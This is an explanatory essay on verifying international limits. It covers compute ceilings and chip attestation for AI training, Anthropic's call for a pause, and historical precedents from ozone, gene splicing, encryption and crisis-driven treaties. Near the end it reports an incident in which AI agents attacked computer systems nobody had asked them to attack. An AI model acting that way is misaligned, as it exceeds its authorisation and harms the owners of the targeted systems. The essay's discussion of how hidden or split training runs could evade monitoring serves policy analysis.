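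The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off can matter in large conflicts, but not how often it was decisive. The test-ban record suggests a mixture of causes. Khrushchev's memoirs fit the theory well, but the American generals who wanted more tests would have opposed a complete ban even with perfect inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents have influence only because safe inspections are usually too weak to satisfy them. The sixteen-year argument over the 150-kiloton limit is hard to reconcile with that reply, because opponents found enough doubt to cause delay even where the measurements were fairly good.

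Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. Some of these may be like the naval treaties, whose members could check on each other without permission, but others probably rely on little more than good faith.

### Counting computation

Proposals to limit AI usually focus on training, the process that produces a model, because training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 arithmetic operations as a possible ceiling for a single training run. It proposes enforcing this with a registry of chips, checks on buyers, reviews of data-centre records and limits built into the hardware.

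An auditor could estimate the size of a run from a few numbers:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

A company with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach the ceiling in about 29 days. To check this, the auditor has to know how many chips were running and at what share of their full speed. That share is valuable information because it shows how efficiently the company trains its models, and an army using the same building would have even more to keep secret.

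Daley describes a possible agreement between the United States and China based on this kind of accounting. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match. Both countries could keep building more powerful models, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.

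Better chips might reduce the need for visits. In *attestation*, a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of its use, which an outsider can check without seeing the model or the training method. This would serve the same purpose for computing as the sensor at the missile factory did for rockets. Daley calls for such channels to be "filterable", so that the inspected country can verify exactly what information leaves its territory. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody knows whether the approach would withstand a great power's intelligence service.

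Daley's main argument is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose that China fears spying and hands over only summary figures. The United States then uses AI to infer more from those figures by combining them with satellite images, data on power use and job advertisements. This helps it spot a hidden training run, but it also learns how often Chinese laboratories run experiments and how reliable their data centres are. China responds by sharing less. Opponents of the agreement in Washington point to the remaining doubt about compliance and demand more access, which worries China further.

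This is like moving from the first row to the second in the invented example above. Better analysis doesn't help if each point of detection now reveals twice as much. But Daley offers reasoning rather than evidence, and the missile treaty shows that better technology can also have the opposite effect. A tool that checks one narrow question is much safer for the inspected country than one that finds patterns in everything.

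A secret data centre poses a different problem, because it would produce no records. A chip registry could help as nuclear accounting does, by comparing the number of chips made with the number inspectors can find, but it would have the same weakness. If factories had made a million advanced chips and the registry was wrong by 1%, the missing 10,000 would be enough for the month-long run described above. Someone could also split a run among several companies or countries so that each part stayed below the limit. As training methods improve, the same limit also allows a more capable model.

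The speed of inspection is at least as important. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite 10^20 operations a second as a possible threshold for regulating a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10^25-operation ceiling in 28 hours. If inspectors needed a week to get permission for a visit, the model would be finished before they arrived and might already have been copied. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as suspending access to each other's markets.

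The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a weapon that states can count and cap, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else because it is behind. The first objection is weaker against Daley's scheme, which counts computing power rather than capability. The second is harder to answer. Daley concedes that verification can't create a shared interest where none exists, and that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival warning.

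### Starting before there is a deal

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might become able to build their own successors. A pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

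*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but added that such regimes took decades to build and "We don't have that long." Anthropic also argued that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. In terms of the two thresholds, that means detection has to be very good. Goldstein adds that the company left out the largest obstacle, getting China to take part. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University, pointed out that the call for a pause came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

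Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they advise technical experts to prepare now even if an agreement seems unlikely. The best example of such preparation is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they could draw on that work.

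Those two decades can be read as support for Anthropic, but they include long periods when governments didn't want a complete ban. The technical work on the missile treaty and the joint explosions moved much faster once leaders were ready. But both projects built on older satellites, seismographs and diplomatic habits, and AI has few equivalents. So the record suggests experts could develop a limited system in a few years if they started before politicians needed it.

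Preparation can also go wrong. After the Geneva scientists reported in 1958, new American data suggested that they had underestimated how hard it was to identify underground tests. The new data were misleading, but they hardened the American position and gave critics of a ban another argument. Four years later, Soviet and American scientists at an unofficial conference endorsed automatic seismic stations. Khrushchev found this encouraging, and Kennedy had to explain that the Americans had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist.

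AI experts could avoid some of this by agreeing on the tests before seeing the results. Daley suggests that laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists from different countries try out monitoring systems in short rounds. They would measure what each system can detect, what confidential information it reveals and how quickly it raises an alarm, and others would repeat the measurements. Governments would still have to decide how large a hidden training run they could tolerate. The complete nuclear test ban opened for signature in 1996, when monitoring was far better than in Kennedy's time, but it still hasn't entered into force, partly because the United States has never ratified it.

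## What do ozone, genetic engineering and encryption add to the record?

In June 1974 two chemists warned that a common family of industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In July a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments with a new way of splicing genes. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford published an idea that would let strangers exchange messages the US government couldn't read. Governments have since ended nearly all use of the chemicals. They left scientists largely to regulate gene splicing themselves, which worked well for decades, and they lost control of encryption.

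Five questions help explain the different outcomes: who bore the burden of the limits, who gained from them, how many producers there were, whether they had a substitute, and whether anyone could detect cheating.

### Ozone: from spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and, above all, spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Scientists had suggested in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause another 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year.

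The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before their government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that this hardly hurt anyone, because people could easily do without the sprays. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned a lot of foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened to the country's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The United States had already borne the cost of its own ban when it called for a worldwide aerosol ban in 1983.

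In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and the talks became more serious. More than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the European Community had proposed a freeze, but the countries settled on a 50% cut.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty required rich countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. It also froze consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could increase their consumption up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. India and China had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of the world's CFCs.

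The limits apply to consumption as well as production, and the treaty defines consumption by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The economist Scott Barrett argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that limiting consumption helps to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, exports 30 and imports 10, so it consumes 80. If the treaty limited only production, the country could halve its output to 50 tonnes, stop exporting and import 30. It would still consume 80 tonnes, and factories elsewhere would have a reason to expand.

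The treaty also bans members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members. It included a threat to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs, but experts found this impractical and members never did it. By 2009 they hadn't needed to use the other restrictions either. Barrett thinks non-members believed the threat because members feared losing business to them, and so had their own reasons to carry it out.

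In 1990 members added a fund through which rich countries pay the extra costs that poorer ones incur by complying. Together, the fund and the trade ban give poorer countries a reason to join. If giving up CFCs cost a country $40 million and staying outside the treaty cost it $15 million in lost trade, it would do better to stay out under the trade ban alone, and would gain nothing by joining if there were only the fund. With both, joining would cost it nothing and save it $15 million. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, although almost half was unspent money from earlier years.

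Members have tightened the limits repeatedly. A panel of experts, many from the industries concerned, advises them on which uses of a chemical have a workable replacement. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover in the 2060s.

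Governments report their own figures, but the chemicals eventually reach the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But monitoring stations are scarce in much of the world. There is also a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Members meeting in November 2026 asked for more research on it and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but couldn't agree on how to run new stations.

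### Why did Montreal succeed where Kyoto did not?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called on rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that left them out or seriously harmed the American economy. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

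Sunstein attributes the contrast mainly to what each treaty offered the United States. The Montreal figures below are the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates from the time, which Barrett had also used. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from the work of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
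|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acted alone | 1,352 | −325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent under Montreal would bring the United States about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent under Kyoto about 4 cents. The Montreal benefits came largely from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs.

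The United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so free riding was not the obstacle it usually is. But it still needed other countries to make cuts to protect the ozone layer in the long run. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

The cost comparison is fairly robust. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of what Kyoto would cost the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and even the lowest was far more than $12 billion. The benefits are less certain because they depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The EPA used a fairly low rate, which gave heavy weight to lives saved in the distant future. Sunstein acknowledges that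 a lower rate would also make cuts in greenhouse gases look much more valuable. Part of the gap between the treaties may therefore come from differences in method. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticized its reliance on cost-benefit analysis and argued that it played down important differences between the two problems.

But Sunstein's main claim is about what American officials believed, so it can be true even if the estimates are wrong. It also helps explain why other governments accepted Kyoto, since several gave up little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when they had already fallen 30% below it. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10%, largely because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed.

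Barrett agrees that ozone was a much easier problem but gives more credit to the design of the treaty. Montreal's cuts were permanent, while Kyoto's targets covered only five years, too short to influence a company planning a power station. Kyoto also had no trade penalties. Canada promised a 6% cut, but by 2003 its emissions were 24% above the 1990 level, and it later withdrew.

Adding Montreal's trade ban to Kyoto would have been difficult. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but two identical products can have very different carbon footprints, depending on how the factory got its electricity. Barrett therefore proposed separate agreements for particular gases and industries. The gases he named included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

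Governments followed this approach in 2016, when they added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Under the amendment they will cut HFCs by 80–85%, with rich countries reaching the final step in 2036 and the last developing countries in 2047. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the 198 members have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. This is good evidence that the design can also work for a climate problem. But many uses of HFCs already had substitutes in 2016, so it is weak evidence on whether the same design would work for coal or oil.

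### Did industry already have the substitutes?

The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. It resisted regulation for more than a decade, then endorsed international limits in 1986. Sunstein attributes the change in American industry's position to its progress on safe substitutes. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed them. If so, the treaty may have done little more than confirm a change already under way.

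According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont's scientists had found possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded. By then CFCs weren't very profitable, partly because the American aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. But customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. Even so, it wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change. According to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007), the new chemicals eventually earned DuPont more than its CFCs had.

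Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty itself led to new research by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, Dugoua did the same for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to this group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after 1987 and articles by 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals so that together they resemble the substitutes before 1987, gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

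Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished inventions, which they would probably have rushed to patent as soon as governments signed. Patents also rose about as much for molecules that companies didn't use in consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause.

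Dugoua's results are strong evidence that the substitutes weren't ready. It's harder to tell how much of the new research was due to the treaty. In March 1988 scientists firmly linked CFCs to the ozone hole, and companies might then have expected strict national laws even without an international agreement.

Maxwell and Briscoe's account fits fairly well with Dugoua's. Chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out how toxic they were, how to make them in bulk and how to adapt equipment to use them. In the meantime, users could make large cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and wasting less. Industry could therefore meet a 50% target with what it knew in 1987, and the target gave companies a reason to work on the harder uses. Governments were lucky that good substitutes were possible, but they probably got them sooner by limiting CFCs before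 the substitutes were ready.

### Genetic engineering: scientists regulate themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer in people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a worldwide pause in certain experiments until scientists understood the risks better. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that Berg later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere had observed the pause. Berg was not a neutral witness, since he had led the call for the pause, and nobody inspected the laboratories.

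The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should continue with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research the agency funded, but they had force in universities because a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

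These limits placed little burden on scientists. They lost some time and had to buy safer equipment, but they could still do much of their planned work with weakened bacteria. They also avoided stricter rules, since Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. As evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the agency relaxed its guidelines.

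Critics objected that the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. The organizers of Asilomar concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to start and end the moratorium. The next year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months while a panel of ordinary residents examined them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that giving the public a say didn't require stopping the research.

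The narrow agenda also helped the meeting succeed. Biologists could agree on how to contain bacteria in a laboratory, but they had no special authority on which human genes it would be right to change, and they would probably not have agreed. Leaving out weapons was more serious. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, but at about the same time their government was setting up a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. An agreement among scientists who wanted to publish their work did little to restrain a military programme.

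By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise way of editing genes. It made altering human embryos practical, and any such change would pass to later generations. In 2015 prominent scientists called for a moratorium on making these changes until there was agreement on safety and ethics. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

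Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the experiment and didn't stop it. Informal rules among scientists depend on colleagues who are willing to object. They work best when only a few laboratories can do the work and all of them care about their reputation and funding. In 2018 far more people had the skills, and one of them apparently expected fame for breaking the rule. He had to reveal the experiment to get credit, but by then the children had been born. Some leading scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium and others thought it unhelpful, partly because they disagreed about the ethical questions that Asilomar had left out.

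### Encryption: why export controls gave way

Until the 1970s, governments and their armed forces were almost the only users of strong encryption, and the United States treated it as a weapon under its export controls. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, in which each person has two keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key will unlock it, so two people can communicate securely without first meeting to share a secret. The best-known version works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very hard.

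The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding encryption research. Engineers were also warned that a conference on the subject might break arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began in 1979 to discuss its concerns openly with universities. They agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer thinks that this agreement made the controls work for a time, and that they lost support when officials stopped consulting the people affected.

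The export rules limited the length of the key, and in the early 1990s American companies could generally export software with 40-bit keys but not much longer ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second needs at most 13 days to find a 40-bit key, but could need nearly 2,300 years to find a 56-bit key. A thousand such computers could find the 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, so a well-equipped criminal could break the software that American companies were offering foreign customers.

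The controls were hard to maintain because the mathematics was public. Anyone who understood the published papers could write a program, and copying a program costs almost nothing. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

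Foreign companies could also supply encryption that American companies couldn't. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Unlike nuclear equipment in 1975, encryption software had too many suppliers for a small group of countries to control.

Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops had begun to need strong encryption. In 1993 the US government tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let officials unlock them with a court order. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and a researcher found a way for users to keep the encryption while disabling official access. The government soon gave up the plan. In 1996 the NRC, an American research body that advises the government, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed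 the disadvantages.

The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that computer code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals court in another case reached a similar conclusion in April 2000, but by then the government had lifted most of the restrictions on retail and freely published software. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The lawsuits added to the pressure on the government, but the commercial case for lifting the controls was probably more important.

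Vermeer judges that the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined people could still get it. The delay may have helped the intelligence agencies. But American software companies lost business to foreign competitors, and weak encryption remained in use long after the rules had gone. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using the old export-strength keys.

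### The three cases compared

| | Ozone | Genetic engineering | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | CFC users, and rich countries through the fund | Scientists, in delays and equipment | American software companies, and users with weak encryption |
| Who gained? | The public and the makers of substitutes | The public, and scientists who avoided stricter laws | Intelligence agencies for a time, and foreign competitors |
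| How many producers? | A few large chemical companies dominated | Few laboratories in 1974, many by 2018 | Hundreds of companies, and any skilled programmer |
| Were there substitutes? | Cheap ones for some uses, and industry developed others | Weakened bacteria for much of the early work | Nothing weaker gave the same security |
| Could others see cheating? | Yes, in the air, but not always where it came from | Mainly when scientists talked or published | Rarely, because copying leaves little trace |
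| Result | Near-complete phase-out | Early success, then a serious breach in 2018 | The United States lifted most controls by 2000 |

Three well-known cases can't show how often any of these conditions leads to success, and choosing famous examples invites selection bias. They do suggest that being able to detect cheating mattered less than it did for nuclear weapons. Biologists kept to their pause in 1974 without any inspections, because it was short and they gave up little. Whether the people under the limits were willing to accept them seems to have mattered more. A chemical company could sell a different refrigerant and a biologist could use a weaker bacterium, but a software company that exported weak encryption was leaving out the security its customers wanted.

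Revising the rules also helped. Parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits as substitutes improved, and the National Institutes of Health loosened its guidelines as the risks proved smaller than expected. The US government was slow to change its encryption rules, although the market had grown enormously since it wrote them.

The conditions also changed, sometimes within a few years. In 1983 the ozone talks were making no progress and DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes, while the NSA had recently reached an understanding with the universities. Someone looking for a precedent that year could reasonably have chosen encryption as the success and ozone as the failure.

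## Does international agreement need a disaster first?

Oil importers agreed to share supplies only after the 1973 embargo, and the ozone talks became more serious after scientists reported the damage over Antarctica. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect AI to follow a similar course. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that governments may not accept binding rules on frontier AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

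### Why AI diplomacy is stuck

The United States is home to most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to limit its own choices with a treaty. China won't accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or to its training methods. Smaller countries mostly want access to the technology and worry that strict rules would drive investment away. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits can't fix this, because the main players want different things.

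Governments also lack the means to enforce rules. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years when it announced the body in 2023. Industry estimates put investment by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The companies hold most of the information about what their models can do, and regulators largely depend on them for it.

A crisis could break the deadlock. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a rare and highly visible shock that holds public attention. During such an event officials have to decide quickly, and opponents find it harder to block them. But attention soon moves on, so the opportunity is short. Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that affect whether governments make good use of it:

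- *Framing*: do people see a shared threat, or somebody else's mistake?
- *Legitimate authority*: can somebody decide quickly, and do others accept their right to do so?
- *Existing institutions*: are there laws, forums and procedures ready to put decisions into practice?
- *Aligned incentives*: do the main parties still want the reform once the emergency is over?

### Four shocks and what followed

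| Shock | Already in place | Main international result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reactor accident, April 1986 | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines | Conventions on reporting accidents and on emergency help | 5 months |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Central banks, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Forum | Financial Stability Board, then the Basel III bank rules | 7 months and 27 months |
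| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | UN norms agreed in 2015 | UN members reaffirmed the norms | Nearly 4 years |
| COVID-19, declared an emergency in January 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) and its health regulations | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years |

Wilkinson and colleagues mention Chernobyl only briefly, but it's probably their best example. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced it. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international early-warning system, and that summer experts in Vienna drafted both conventions in four weeks. They worked fast because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Governments had been unwilling to make those guidelines binding.

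Both conventions are still in force, but they require little. A government has to report a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, though accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts were too small to harm people outside Russia, so the duty to report may not have applied, but other governments had no way to force an answer. Governments took eight years to agree on a convention about the safety of reactors. Its members review each other's reports, and there are no penalties.

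The 2008 financial crisis led to more demanding rules. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The following April they turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger board that coordinates regulators. The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors, then wrote Basel III. These rules raised the minimum shareholders' money a bank must have from 2% of its risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. For a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, the requirement rose from $2 billion to $7 billion, including the buffer.

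Neither body can compel a country to follow its rules. Most large economies wrote Basel III into their own laws anyway, but slowly. The committee agreed on the last part in 2017, and Britain scheduled it to take effect in January 2027. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the new system, although the crisis had hurt many of them.

WannaCry was a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and the government later strengthened its arrangements for dealing with cyberattacks.

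The WannaCry attack is much weaker evidence that disasters lead to international agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues think it helped governments clarify that hospitals and other critical services are off limits. But a UN group of experts had already agreed in 2015 on a norm against attacking critical infrastructure, and a successor group broke up in June 2017, a month after the attack, without agreeing on a report.

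During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly acted alone and competed for vaccines, although WHO rules already required them to report outbreaks and share information. The official death toll is more than 7 million, but estimates of the true toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they left important commitments on vaccines and funding vague or non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues blame weak institutions, distrust of experts and the dispute over where the virus came from.

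What each agreement required of its members explains how quickly governments agreed better than the size of the disaster does. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, yet the Pandemic Agreement took about thirteen times as long as the two nuclear conventions. The main duty under the 1986 nuclear conventions was to tell other countries about an accident. In the pandemic talks, poorer countries wanted a share of vaccines in return for samples of new viruses, and rich countries and drug companies had a lot to lose. Basel III was also expensive, but its common standards let a country strengthen its banks with less fear of losing business to foreign ones.

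### Crises without agreements, and agreements without crises

All of these cases began with a crisis, so they can't show that agreement requires one. This is selection bias, although Wilkinson and colleagues reduce it by including COVID-19 as a failure. They also cite climate change as a crisis that has produced commitments too weak for the problem.

A further difficulty is that the researchers worked out the conditions for success after they knew how each case had ended. One condition is that the harm should fall on all major powers alike. They say this was true in 2008, when every major economy faced bank failures. But no large bank failed in Canada or Australia, and China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009. COVID-19 disrupted life in every major economy. Shared harm therefore doesn't distinguish the success in 2008 from the failure during COVID-19 very well. Trust in experts and in the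 responsible institutions distinguishes them better.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 is a closer comparison with Chernobyl, because it was also a severe reactor accident and governments could again negotiate through the IAEA. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade their old reactors. In 2015 governments rejected it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Upgrading reactors costs much more than reporting an accident, which supports the view that the burden an agreement imposes matters at least as much as the shock that prompts it.

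Governments have also reached agreements without a disaster. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets members inspect each other's stations. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely. These were fairly easy cases, since few countries had to give up anything they badly wanted. The INF Treaty was harder, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles they had spent heavily to build, although neither had ever fired one in war.

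A near miss can also change what governments want. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and learned how slow and unreliable their communications were. In 1963, they set up a direct line between their capitals.

A disaster isn't necessary for agreement, and it often isn't enough. It seems to help most when much of the preparatory work is already done and the remedy requires fairly little sacrifice. Wilkinson and colleagues say only that lasting regimes "rarely" come from foresight alone. Their case is strongest for burdensome limits on something the most powerful countries value, such as frontier AI, but the INF Treaty shows that countries can reach even this kind of agreement without a disaster.

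### The warnings and promises of 2026

In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The Chatham House account implies that this would not lead to an international agreement, because the damage was small, people could blame one company, and no international body had the authority to respond. No agreement has followed so far, which is some evidence for the account because the paper came out in March, before the outcome was known.

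In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, the other being that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought this had changed, and that an extra year or two could allow a lot of useful safety work.

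The plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government help because of legal obstacles. American competition law caused the oil importers a similar problem in the 1970s. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if each side can verify what the other is doing.

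Anthropic committed only to the first step. It has since brought in evaluators and paused some model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In a follow-up on 30 November, Amodei announced a trial rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. He also called for a law requiring companies to assess risks, accept audits and embedded evaluators, and keep to a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

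Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But one company's delay has little effect on the whole field while others keep going, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026).

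The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought in more companies but committed them to less. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation in response to an alarming run of safety failures. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

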